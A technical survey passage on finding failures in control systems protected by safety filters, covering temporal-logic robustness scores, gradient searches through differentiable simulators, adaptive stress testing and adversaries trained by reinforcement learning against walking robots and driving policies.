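ForeSee's developers compared it with Breach on 30 requirements for a car transmission, a fuel controller and a floating robot, with 30 repetitions each. ForeSee succeeded more often on 25 requirements. On four of those, Breach found a violation in at most two repetitions and ForeSee in at least 29. Breach did much better on one requirement that was violated only when all its conditions failed together, so no single condition was the right one to follow.

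Putting the signals on the same scale is not a reliable alternative. One requirement limited a car's speed to 135 and its engine speed to 4,780. Multiplying the car's speed by 100 brought both signals into the thousands but gave Breach its worst result, while scaling the car's speed down gave the best. This is probably because the smaller margin sets the score, so shrinking the car's speed made the search follow the condition that was easier to violate.

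The competition results for three transmission requirements show a similar benefit. Each requires the car to stay below a certain speed if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute. Each entry gives the number of successful trials out of ten, then the average number of simulations in those trials.

| Speed limit | Random sampling | Ψ-TaLiRo, ordinary robustness | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|
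| 35 for 4 seconds | 10 (157) | 10 (305) | 10 (108) |
| 50 for 8 seconds | 10 (472) | 6 (782) | 10 (252) |
| 65 for 20 seconds | 10 (327) | 9 (472) | 10 (149) |

Random sampling beat the Bayesian search on all three, although the Bayesian search had to split its budget among ten requirements. ForeSee beat both. But on the pacemaker, where both conditions concern the same signal and so have the same units, ForeSee failed in all ten trials. Random sampling succeeded in eight trials with the free form of input and six with the fixed form.

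A tester can also keep a separate statistical model for each condition. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) tests this on an artificial problem with one input. With separate models, the search reached the failing area after about 17 tests on average, while a search using a single model of the combined score spent many tests in the wrong part of the range.

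These results may not fully carry over to safety filters. In the industrial designs that *Stochastic Local Search* addresses, switching depends strongly on the shape of the input signal and less on the system's state. A safety filter switches mainly because of the state, which a tester controls only indirectly.

### Deadlines and the timing of a failure

Suppose the backup must take over within 0.3 s of h falling below 0.2. The simulator might record whether the backup has taken over as +1 or −1. Ordinary robustness is then 1 whether the backup takes over after 0.05 s or 0.29 s, and −1 if it takes 0.31 s. This gives the optimiser no information that a delay is approaching the 0.3 s limit.

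*Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) introduces temporal operators that average the score over time. For this deadline, a takeover after s seconds would score 1 − s/0.3. The score falls from 0.83 at 0.05 s to 0.33 at 0.2 s and 0.03 at 0.29 s, so the search can use it to move toward longer delays. The simulation also needs small enough time steps. Khandait and colleagues note that FalCAuN's control points must be no further apart than the shortest time limit in the formula. In the competition, the control points were at least 0.5 s apart, which is too coarse for this test.

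Ordinary robustness can also fail to reflect later events in a long run. If the cart approaches the wall three times and stops 0.5 m away the first time, the later approaches affect the score only if they come closer. CRLFal's policy can still learn from them, because it receives its causation-based reward at every step. On the three transmission requirements in the table above, CRLFal succeeded in every trial, after 34, 53 and 35 simulations on average. The comparison does not separate the effect of this reward from that of reinforcement learning, and it again involves no filter. *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications through Causation-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such rewards to train controllers, and smooths them because causation scores can jump too.

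*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the search the critical time, the moment that determines a run's robustness. In its example, lowering the signal at that moment reduces the score from 0.6 to 0.54. For a filtered system, this moment may come well after the mistake. When the faulty cart crashes, the smallest simulated gap occurs almost two seconds after the filter should have started braking. A search therefore also needs the time when the filter takes over.

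## Gradient searches through differentiable simulators

A score-based search gets only one number from each run. A differentiable simulator can also calculate how the safety margin changes with every starting value and every disturbance. In the first run of the earlier wind search, all three pushes were 0.5 m/s² and the smallest gap was 0.89 m. The derivatives of that gap with respect to the three pushes are −1.72, −0.72 and −0.02, so the first push does the most harm. The earlier search needed two more runs to show this. A gradient search can use the derivatives to raise all three pushes to their limit of 1 m/s², and the cart crashes in the second simulation.

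### The chain rule for a filtered step

Let k be the nominal controller, φ the filter, w the disturbance and F one step of the simulator:

x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t, w_t), with u_t = φ(x_t, k(x_t)).

Suppose the search changes a quantity θ, such as the starting speed or one gust. The effect on the state then follows the rule

dx_{t+1}/dθ = [∂F/∂x + ∂F/∂u · (∂φ/∂x + ∂φ/∂u_nom · ∂k/∂x)] · dx_t/dθ + ∂F/∂w · dw_t/dθ.

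The terms in square brackets are the plant's own response, the filter's reaction to the changed state, and the nominal controller's reaction to the extent that the filter passes it on. The derivative of the smallest margin is ∇m(x_t) · dx_t/dθ, evaluated at the time t when the minimum occurs.

Backpropagation through time evaluates this product in reverse. The program simulates the run once, stores the states, and works backwards from the critical moment to the start. One backward pass gives the derivatives for every θ. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, timed this for ten simulated drones in a wind field described by 1,280 numbers. A run took 0.63 seconds without derivatives and 0.71 seconds with them. Estimating them by changing one number at a time would take 1,280 extra runs, or about 13 minutes. Derivatives add more time when the simulator also renders camera images. For a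 car at an intersection, they raised the time from 2.2 to 6.7 seconds.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, give an explicit formula for a CBF filter with one constraint and no limits on the command. Let η = ∇h · (f + G u_nom) + α(h), which is negative when the nominal command violates the constraint, and let a = Gᵀ∇h. Then

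- if η ≥ 0, u = u_nom, and the derivative of u with respect to u_nom is the identity I;
- if η < 0, u = u_nom − ηa/‖a‖², and the derivative is I − aaᵀ/‖a‖².

An inactive filter passes on the nominal controller's derivative unchanged, while an active filter removes the derivative's component along a, the direction in which it corrects the command. At η = 0 the command is continuous but its derivative jumps, so the derivative is undefined there and software returns the value from one side or the other.

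Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for filters that choose the nearest command in a safe set. They warn that an optimiser can get stuck indefinitely if the removed component is the only one that would improve the objective.

### One step of the cart

The cart's filter uses h = d − v²/10 and α(h) = h, so the largest command it allows is 5d/v − v/2 − 5. The nominal controller holds the speed. A simple simulator with steps of 0.1 s computes d′ = d − 0.1v and v′ = v + 0.1(u + w), where w is a push towards the wall. At 10 m/s, the derivatives of the next speed v′ are:

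| Gap | Filter | With respect to nominal command | With respect to push | With respect to current speed | With respect to current gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Inactive | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 m | Changeover | 0.1 or 0 | 0.1 | 1 or 0.85 | 0 or 0.05 |
| 15 m | Active | 0 | 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.05 |

At 15 m the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² even if the nominal command changes slightly, so the gradient is zero and can't guide a search over nominal commands, as on the plateau in the previous section. The push keeps its full effect during the step because the filter cannot react until its next reading. An extra 1 m/s of speed shrinks to 0.875 m/s because the filter brakes harder. Gradients are therefore more useful for choosing starting states and disturbances than for choosing nominal commands.

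The filter's command depends on the gradient of the learned barrier h, so the command's derivative depends on the second derivatives of h. If h is a ReLU network, backpropagation computes these second derivatives as zero and misses the jumps in gradient between the network's linear regions, even though those jumps can change the command abruptly. Networks with smooth activation functions do not have this problem.

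### KING and the black-box searches before it

Attacks on driving software were the main early test of whether gradients are worth the effort of obtaining them. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) searched without access to derivatives. It changed the path of one nearby vehicle in recorded traffic, simulated the new laser-scanner readings and scored the plan that the driving system produced. Bayesian optimisation raised one system's collision rate from 8.5% in the original scenes to 28.5% with 75 trials per scene, and a genetic algorithm reached 23.3% with 1,600. Two methods that estimate gradients by comparing scores reached only 19.1% and 14.6%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a score that does not vary smoothly. The tests were open-loop, meaning that the system made one five-second plan and could not revise it as the other vehicle moved.

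*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) attacks a driving policy in closed loop, so the policy reacts at each step. Its simulator moves every car as a kinematic bicycle. The search uses exact derivatives of this simplified model to adjust the steering and acceleration of the other cars and bring one of them close to the policy's car. It counts as successful only if the other cars stay on the road and do not hit one another.

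The derivative can follow a direct path, through the effect of an attacking car's commands on its own motion, and an indirect path, through the policy's observations and reactions. KING keeps only the direct path. The policy still reacts in the simulation, but the derivative treats its actions as fixed. The experiments covered 80 routes with one, two and four other cars, and allowed 180 seconds of computing per route.

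| Search | Scenarios with a collision | Computing time to reach 50% | Time per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 66.7% | 9.7 s | 1.4 s |
| Bayesian optimisation | 65.0% | 14.3 s | 1.7 s |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm | 68.3% | 8.2 s | 1.4 s |
| Gradients, both paths | 75.8% | 16.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Gradients, direct path only | 82.5% | 7.8 s | 1.9 s |

Random search broke the policy in two-thirds of the scenarios, so many of its failures were easy to find. KING's speed advantage also depends on the size of the search. With one other car and 160 numbers to choose, random search reached 50% slightly sooner than KING. With four cars and 640 numbers, KING took 6.4 seconds and the fastest gradient-free method took 9.4.

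The direct path's success may not carry over to filtered systems, because this path omits the filter's reaction. Suppose a gust adds 0.1 m/s to the cart's speed when it is at 15 m and moving at 10 m/s. After three seconds, the gust has lowered h by about 0.31 m if the commands are held fixed, but by only 0.01 m if the filter reacts. The direct path therefore gets the sign of the effect right but overstates its size by a factor of about 30. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the indirect path matters more when the policy is harder to break.

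They also used the failures for training. They kept about 300 scenarios in which a rule-based expert could avoid the crash, trained the policy on the expert's driving in most of them, and tested it on the rest. The policy's collision rate on the held-out scenarios fell from 100% to 29%. More training on ordinary traffic alone reduced it to 57%, so over half of the improvement may have come from a general change in driving style. On hand-written intersection scenarios, ordinary traffic alone did not help, but training on both kinds of data cut the collision rate from 17% to 8%.

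### Finding more than one failure

Plain gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point, so it usually ends in the nearest failure and can miss others. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a generative model on disturbances that cause failures. For an inverted pendulum, the model found two groups of such disturbances, steady torques to the left and steady torques to the right. A gradient search that starts with a slight torque to the right strengthens it at every step until the pendulum falls, and misses the failures caused by torque to the left.

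Dawson and colleagues replace descent with sampling. They draw disturbances w from a distribution proportional to

p₀(w) · exp(−τ[J* − J(w)]₊),

where p₀ is the probability of w in normal operation, J is a cost that is high in bad runs, J* is the cost that counts as failure, and [·]₊ is roughly the positive part. Each step of their Langevin sampler moves w along the gradient of the logarithm of this expression and adds random noise. An acceptance test then rejects some moves so that the samples follow the intended distribution. The factor τ starts at zero, where the sampler explores normal conditions, and rises towards one, where failures carry more weight. In the pendulum example, samples can spread to both sides before the search concentrates on failures.

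RADIUM alternates between this search and repairing the policy. The repair step samples new policy parameters that lower the cost function on the current failures but stay close to the original policy. The next search looks for failures of the repaired policy, because the earlier ones may no longer occur.

Gradient-based methods left fewer failures than gradient-free methods in simulated problems without cameras. This advantage was weaker in problems with cameras, where ordinary gradient descent did no better than a black-box search, possibly because objects that hide one another make the image's derivatives unreliable. RADIUM's acceptance test can reject the large steps that such derivatives produce.

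The researchers also tested a one-tenth-scale car that drives with a depth camera:

| Policy | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs | Failures in 20 runs on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% (5 runs) |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% (1 run) |

The hardware result is encouraging but weak. If both policies were equally likely to fail, the six failures would still split at least this favourably for the repaired policy about 9% of the time. The original policy failed far more often on the car than in simulation, so the simulator underestimated the risk. The policy included a hand-designed collision avoidance controller, but no learned safety filter.

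### Gradients and learned filters since 2025

Much of the recent work that differentiates through a filter trains controllers. Chen and colleagues differentiate through complete filtered runs to remove spots where the filter would trap a robot short of its goal. When there are several obstacles, they merge the barriers into one smooth function so that the explicit formula still applies. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) backpropagates through a quadratic program that enforces safety with a backup policy. *A Differentiable Interior-Point Method in Single Precision* (2026) supplies a differentiable solver and uses it to train a filtered controller for several robots. Researchers could use the same tools to search for failures by varying the disturbances instead of the controller's parameters.

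Some learned filters are also becoming easier to differentiate. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) penalises steep gradients during training, which makes the learned margin smoother. In a simulated car, the filter's average correction was 45% smaller than a switching filter's with the penalty and 13% smaller without it. A smoother margin should also help a gradient search, although this experiment did not test that.

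*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a learned barrier in a quadratic program and assesses the CBF condition by the closed loop's behaviour instead of proving it, so a thorough search for failures would be valuable. Its filter can violate the constraint, but violations are penalised. If the penalty is p/2 times the square of the violation, an active filter multiplies the derivative's component along a by 1/(1 + p‖a‖²) instead of removing it. For the cart at 10 m/s with p = 100, about 0.25% of that component remains.

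*GUARDIAN* (2026) comes closer to an attack on a filtered system. Its attacker knows the network that estimates the state from sensor readings, and slightly changes a reading to move the estimate towards a chosen false state. This can cause a safety violation unless the filter allows for such errors. But the attack targets the estimate at one moment rather than the smallest margin over a run. None of these experiments uses gradients through the complete loop to search for failures of a learned barrier.

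Attacks on driving policies have advanced further. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) restores the gradient through the driving policy, which KING omitted. The method copies the part of the network that plans the car's path and attaches a small network that feeds it the true positions of other cars, so the gradient can pass through the planner without passing through a video renderer. To avoid finding the same failure repeatedly, the search sorts attacks into a grid by approach angle and timing and keeps the closest encounter in each cell. It discards the 15% of attacks that leave no safe escape.

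Training on 50 such scenes reduced the closed-loop collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% for one planner and from 37.5% to 19.2% for another. When the second planner trained on the first one's scenes instead, its collision rate fell by only 6.7 percentage points, so failures found for one planner are a poor substitute for failures found by attacking the other directly.

### Savings, bias and replay

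Seyam and colleagues used about 30 GPU-hours to search for each planner's scenes. They estimate that a search without gradients on the real planner would need roughly 4,300 GPU-hours, because it would have to render a video for every attempt. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of gradients, since a black-box search on the copied planner would also avoid rendering.

*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) extends gradient search to simulators that provide no gradients. The method fits a neural network to recorded runs, turns it into an explicit formula and uses an optimiser to minimise the robustness of an STL requirement. On competition benchmarks, this took orders of magnitude fewer runs of the real system than searches that do not model its motion. Gradient methods can be used to optimise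 robustness, although *D4+* (2025) argues that they cannot because robustness is neither convex nor smooth. A gradient does not require convexity, and minima and maxima have derivatives except where two values tie, though the lack of smoothness does cause errors.

For example, with the earlier filter that checks the cart every 0.1 s, the derivative of the margin with respect to the starting gap is 1 almost everywhere. Yet a cart that starts a metre further away has the same margin, because the margin jumps between the two starting gaps. Contacts cause similar jumps, such as when a robot's foot just catches the edge of a step. Simulators can soften the contact to obtain a useful derivative, but this changes the system being differentiated. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of fast sampling assumes a smoothness that rigid contact violates. *Sim2CBF* (2026) builds its filter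 from forward simulations, without using model derivatives. KING's results provide little evidence about this problem, because its bicycle model has no contacts and each run ends at the first collision.

Over long runs, gradients can nearly vanish or become too large for an optimiser to use, even in smooth systems. While the cart's filter is active, h shrinks as e^(−t), so the effect of a change in the starting h shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over ten seconds. In the example from Choi and colleagues, a filter lets an internal state grow as e^t, so the effect of a change in that state's starting value grows by the same factor.

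Walter and colleagues use a training method that cuts each run into short pieces and estimates what follows each piece with a learned value function. Without a safety filter, it beat two methods that don't use simulator gradients on a pendulum and a quadrotor, but did substantially worse on a noisy household energy system. Anyone using this approach to test a value-function filter would need an independent estimate of what follows each piece, because the filter's own network may contain the error that the search is meant to find.

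Many testers have no access to derivatives. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats a commercial driving system with safety overrides as a black box and disturbs the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. A gradient search on such a system would need a learned copy of it, which would have its own errors.

Any failure found in a simplified or learned model must therefore be replayed in the full simulator. Even the cart's simple simulator can produce a false alarm. During each 0.1 s step, it moves the cart at the speed it had when the step began, so a cart that brakes fully from 10 m/s appears to need 10.5 m to stop instead of 10 m. A cart that starts 10 m away therefore appears to crash, but a more accurate simulation shows that it does not. Kötz and colleagues replay every candidate on the original system and, as in ARIsTEO, refit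 the model if the failure does not recur.

Replay cannot recover failures that the model does not reproduce. If the model leaves out the braking delay from the earlier example, the cart appears to stop safely from 10 m, so the search gives testers no reason to replay that start. They therefore need to run some searches directly in the full simulator, even if each run takes much longer.

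## Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

Gradient search needs derivatives from the simulator or from a learned copy of it. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error to collect more reward, needs only a simulator it can run many times. In an attack on a filtered system, the policy being trained is the adversary. It observes the closed loop at every step, picks the next gust, push or sensor error, and earns reward when the safety margin falls.

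### A game against a frozen filter

The tester first freezes the filter φ and the nominal controller k, so that neither changes during the test. The adversary is a policy π that turns the current state into a disturbance w_t = π(x_t). Training looks for the π that minimises

J(π) = E[ min over t ≤ T of m(x_t) ], with x_{t+1} = F(x_t, φ(x_t, k(x_t)), w_t) and ‖w_t‖ ≤ W.

Here m is the safety margin, F is one step of the simulator, W is the largest disturbance allowed, T is the length of a run, and E is the average over the starting states.

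Standard reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and the smallest margin is not a sum. Some testers therefore penalise the adversary for every step that the system survives. Others reuse the recursion behind the safety value function, but with the filter's own command in place of the best possible one:

V_φ(x) = min{ m(x), min over w of V_φ(x′) }.

V_φ(x) is the worst margin this filter can end up with starting from x. It is never above V(x), the worst margin under the best possible control. If V(x) is positive and V_φ(x) is negative, a perfect adversary can force a failure that a better filter would have avoided.

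A trained adversary only approximates the minimum over w, so its failure rate is a lower bound on what a perfect adversary would achieve from the same starting states. A crash proves that the simulated system can fail, but a low crash rate may mean that the filter is good or that the adversary was poorly trained.

The earlier wind search fixed the whole signal before each run, whereas this adversary reacts during the run. If the start never varies and the simulation has no randomness, reacting gives no advantage in principle, because a tester could record the adversary's choices and replay them as a fixed signal. Reacting can help when the start varies. Suppose the cart approaches at 10 m/s and its filter brakes fully when the gap equals the stopping distance, which is 10 m at that speed. A push of 1 m/s² between the second and fourth seconds causes a crash if the cart starts at 30 m, because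 the cart is braking then. If the cart starts at 60 m, the same push ends before braking begins. It raises the speed to 12 m/s, so the filter starts braking at a gap of 14.4 m instead of 10 m, and the cart stops in time. An adversary that pushes whenever the brakes are on causes a crash from both starts.

Some adversaries also observe the filter's command u_t before choosing the disturbance, so their policy is π(x_t, u_t). This matches the definition of V, in which the adversary moves second.

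### Adaptive stress testing

With a large enough W, an adversary can break any filter, so a tester may prefer to know the likeliest failure instead of the worst one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the disturbances that maximise

p(w_0 | x_0) × p(w_1 | x_1) × … , subject to the run ending in failure,

where p is the probability density of each disturbance in normal operation. Their adversary earns log p at every step. At the end of the run it receives a bonus R if the system has failed, and otherwise loses the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failure.

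For example, the cart starts 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s with its brakes fully on. The push in each of the next three seconds follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², cut off at ±1 m/s².

| Pushes (m/s²) | Smallest gap | Log-likelihood relative to still air |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 2 m | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.15, 0 | 1.3 m | −0.4 |
| 1, 0.53, 0 | 0 m | −2.6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.5 m | −6 |

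A search for the lowest robustness leads to the case in the last row. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, which is the case in the third row. That case is just enough to cause a collision and is about 30 times as likely as the last.

The bonus R must be large enough that a crash earns more than a miss. If R is 0, the third row earns −2.6 in total, while the second earns −0.4 − 1.3 = −1.7, so the adversary learns to produce a light breeze and never causes a crash. If R is 10, the crash earns 7.4. Lee and colleagues therefore call for a large difference between the bonus and the penalty for a miss. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, also warn that an adversary rewarded for likely actions can learn to take only those. They tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian using Go-Explore, an algorithm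 for problems where the reward gives little guidance. It found failures without using the miss distance, in scenarios where other reinforcement learning methods found none. This is relevant to filters because a filter that always stops the cart 0.5 m from the wall makes the miss distance just as uninformative.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that alerts pilots to the risk of a mid-air collision. They received it as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read, so their adversary used tree search to choose sequences of seeds for the simulator's random number generator. Replaying a sequence reproduces the run exactly, so the method also suits a filter whose switch has a timer or other memory. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more likely failures and did so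 more efficiently.

In a differential version, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side and rewarded encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor did not. To look for crashes that a learned filter causes, testers could run one simulator with the filter and the other without it.

The method needs a believable distribution p over disturbances. Weather records can supply one for wind, but nobody has one for how people shove a robot. The legged-robot experiments described below limit the size of the disturbances instead, so they provide little evidence of how often the failures would happen in use.

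### The 2024 attack on a walking robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* that a learned adversary can find much that standard tests miss. They attacked neural networks that make a four-legged ANYmal robot walk. These controllers had no safety filter, so the results apply to the search method, not to filters.

The simpler controller made the robot walk forward on flat ground in simulation, and the tester could push the robot's body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. Shi and colleagues tried four standard tests: a constant push, random pushes every two seconds, pushes of maximum strength at the same rate, and short impacts. None caused a failure in 1,000 trials. A trained adversary with the same force limits made the robot fall every time. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to attack the controller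 by joystick, and only three made the robot fall.

The adversary lost one point for every step that the robot stayed up. Smaller rewards for tilting, shaking and excessive joint torque guided it before the first fall. Another term penalised large weights in its network, because otherwise it flipped between maximum pushes in opposite directions, which real disturbances rarely do.

The search's success depended on the choice of reward. When Shi and colleagues reversed the walking controller's own training reward, the adversary made the robot walk badly but never made it fall. A fall ended the run, so the adversary could no longer earn reward from the controller's penalties for bad walking. A tester using that adversary could have mistakenly reported that the controller was robust.

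Shi and colleagues then retrained the controller on the attacks and trained a new adversary against it, which again made the robot fall. However, the first adversary could push sideways in only one direction, while the second could push in both and relied mainly on the newly allowed direction. The result shows that retraining protected the robot against a particular attack but left it vulnerable to another. It does not show that weaknesses remained within the original limits.

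The same procedure gave different results on a stronger controller, which a team had used in an underground robotics competition. The adversary could give misleading speed commands, add errors of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its orientation, and push its feet with up to 15 N. No single kind of attack caused a fall, but every combination of two did. An attack that combined commands and orientation errors also toppled the real robot. New adversaries failed against the retrained controller in simulation and on the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. Retraining probably improved the controller, since it also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original had not. But each adversary's training run tends to settle on one form of attack, so a few unsuccessful runs cannot rule out other attacks that would work.

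### Training the adversary and the filter together

An adversary can help train a filter before anyone uses it to test the filter. ISAACS, which Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac introduced in 2023, trains a backup policy and a disturbance policy against each other. A third network, the critic, estimates the resulting safety margin. The backup policy is trained to raise this estimate and the disturbance policy to lower it, so the pair approximates the maximum and minimum in the definition of V. In operation, the critic and the backup policy form a switching filter.

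Such training can cycle, with each side adapting to the other's latest strategy. It can also settle on an adversary strategy that is too simple. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that an adversary whose reward is the exact opposite of the controller's tends to apply the maximum disturbance all the time. The controller then overfits to that disturbance and copes poorly with others. They added a reward for staying below the maximum, which made the adversary adjust its strength as the controller improved.

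To address the circling, *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the disturbance a faster learning rate than the controller, so that the disturbance stays close to its best response to the controller. The critic's updates also account for how both policies will react to them. The paper proves that training converges to a local equilibrium if it starts close enough to one, but a quite different kind of disturbance could still be stronger.

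Wang and colleagues compared methods by running tournaments on a simulated pendulum, which the controller had to swing up and hold upright while the adversary applied torque. With each of two learning algorithms, A2C and SAC, they trained a controller and an adversary using MAGICS, MAGICS without its change to the critic, and an ordinary baseline. Every controller then played every adversary trained with the same algorithm.

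| Controller | Wins against its own training partner | Wins against the other two adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| MAGICS, A2C | 78.8% | 67.4%, 74.6% |
| Without the critic change, A2C | 40.6% | 36.4%, 38.2% |
| Baseline, A2C | 53.0% | 59.6%, 58.0% |
| MAGICS, SAC | 66.5% | 63.25%, 80.75% |
| Without the critic change, SAC | 57.5% | 51.5%, 83.0% |
| Baseline, SAC | 80.25% | 61.25%, 60.25% |

These matches test the idea that a controller's training partner is a poor choice for evaluating it because the two share blind spots. In five of the six rows, at least one outside adversary beat the controller more often than its own partner did, but about four would be expected by chance because each row has two outside adversaries. The largest gap, in the last row, can be explained more simply by a weak partner. The baseline's SAC adversary lost at least 80% of its matches against each of the three controllers,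 not just the one it trained with. The tournament is therefore better evidence that testing against weak adversaries overestimates a controller's performance than that partners share blind spots. A tester who had only this adversary would have put the baseline's win rate at 80% instead of 60%.

The pendulum experiment had no filter, but Wang and colleagues also tested filters on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables. They built one value-based filter with MAGICS and another with ISAACS, and trained both in simulation against tugs of up to 50 N. A person then pulled the real robot from different angles. The robot stayed up for all 25 seconds with the MAGICS filter, although the force peaked above 120 N, but it fell under a lower peak force with the ISAACS filter. The person was independent of both training processes, which is an advantage, but did not pull the robot the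 same way in both tests.

### Filters that consult the adversary

An adversary from joint training is also limited as a tester because it has learned to respond to the backup policy, while the deployed system mostly follows the nominal controller with corrections from the filter. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* that such an adversary may not be the worst case for the commands their filter produces. They therefore train it further against many controllers taken from different stages of several training runs.

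Their filter then consults this adversary in every control cycle. The critic Q(x, u, w) estimates the safety value if the controller applies u in state x and the disturbance is w. The filter looks for the command closest to the nominal one that satisfies

Q(x, u, π(x, u)) ≥ β(V(x)),

where β is an increasing function that sets how much of the safety value must remain after one step. The adversary's predicted response π(x, u) replaces a search over all disturbances, which would take too long.

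In simulation, a Go2 robot walked while the adversary applied a force of up to 50 N at any point on its torso. In 50 trials per method, the robot stayed safe in 100% with the new filter, 38% with a switching filter and 16% without a filter. The comparison favours the new filter because the test adversary was the same policy that the filter uses, which let it predict each push, unlike the switching filter.

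*Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test for a harder requirement, strict reach-avoid-stay, in which the robot must reach a target without failing and remain safely inside it from the moment it first enters. The task policy walks towards a 25 cm gap, and the filter has to turn the walk into a jump and a stable landing. The filter uses one value function for staying safe in the target and another for getting to a state from which staying is possible. An adversary pushed the simulated Go2's torso with up to 30 N, in any direction and at any point, over 1,000 episodes per filter.

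| Filter | Avoids failure | Reaches the far side | Crosses, lands and stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids failure only | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reaches the target, need not stay | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Strict reach-avoid-stay | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The strict filter was clearly the best at the task, but it still failed in 131 of the 1,000 episodes, against the kind of adversary its constraint is designed to handle. The paper's theorem assumes exact value functions and a start from which success is possible, so these failures do not contradict it, but they show how far a trained filter can fall short of the theorem. Oh and colleagues also demonstrated the jump on a real Go2, but used the adversarial pushes only in simulation.

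Both adversaries learned to minimise the output of the filter's own critic, which is a reason to expect them to miss the same failures as the critic. Suppose the cart may meet either a push that reduces its braking by 1 m/s² or an oil patch that reduces it by 2 m/s². From 10 m/s, it needs 12.5 m to stop with the push and 16.7 m with the oil. The critic's estimate is correct for the push but only 11.1 m for the oil, so an adversary that minimises the critic's output always chooses the push. A filter that keeps the cart 12.5 m from the wall passes every such test. An adversary with a reward based on the simulated gap to the wall would try the oil, and the cart would hit the wall at 5 m/s.

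### ConDR against two opponents

The tests of ConDR show how much a filter's apparent safety depends on the opponent. ConDR tries to keep its learned value below the true one. Let g(x) be the present margin, τ the time remaining and N the output of a neural network. The learned value is

V(τ, x) = g(x) − τ · softplus(N(τ, x)).

Softplus is always positive, so the value cannot exceed the present margin. The training loss then pushes the value's rate of change ε past what the exact equation requires. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this shifted equation is never above the true value and at most ετ below it. The trained network only approximates that solution, so they tested it in closed loop.

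Givens and colleagues compared ConDR with DeepReach, MADR and a combination of ConDR and MADR. In the two aircraft problems, one opponent simply pursues. The stronger one, which they call the learned adversary, takes the worst-case turn according to a DeepReach value function. It was not trained by reinforcement learning, and they used the same fixed DeepReach model against every filter.

In the first set of tests, every run began in a verified safe state. The table gives collision rates for 400 starts per training seed, with five seeds for the three-state-variable problem and three for the six-state-variable problem. The second number is the standard deviation across seeds.

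| Filter | 3 variables, pursuit | 3 variables, learned | 6 variables, pursuit | 6 variables, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 21.5% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepReach | 4.6 ± 0.5% | 4.0 ± 4.2% | 3.4 ± 0.8% | 9.8 ± 0.8% |
| ConDR | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.4 ± 0.5% | 2.1 ± 0.5% | 7.8 ± 1.0% |
| MADR | 9.0 ± 1.7% | 17.2 ± 1.0% | 4.8 ± 0.6% | 11.3 ± 1.5% |
| ConDR with MADR | 7.7 ± 0.2% | 15.3 ± 1.8% | 4.3 ± 0.0% | 11.8 ± 0.6% |

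Results on the problem with six variables support the claim that a weak adversary makes a filter look safe. ConDR's collision rate was 2.1% against the pursuit opponent but 7.8% against the learned adversary. Without a filter, the rates were much closer, at 14.0% and 16.0%. An adversary's success against the unfiltered system is therefore a poor guide to its strength against a filtered one.

The evidence on shared blind spots is mixed. In the problem with three variables, the learned adversary nearly doubled MADR's collision rate but did no better than simple pursuit against DeepReach, the method the adversary came from. A shared error would produce this pattern. But with six variables, the same kind of adversary almost tripled DeepReach's collision rate. The five networks behind the 4.0% average for three variables also differed widely. With a standard deviation of 4.2 points, at least one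 must have collided in about 6% of runs or more, and at least one in about 2% or fewer.

MADR's training includes simulated runs in which the disturbance follows the gradient of MADR's own current value function. This did not protect it from an adversary that came from another network. The choice of training opponent may not be the cause of this failure, because MADR also labelled more unsafe states as safe than DeepReach did.

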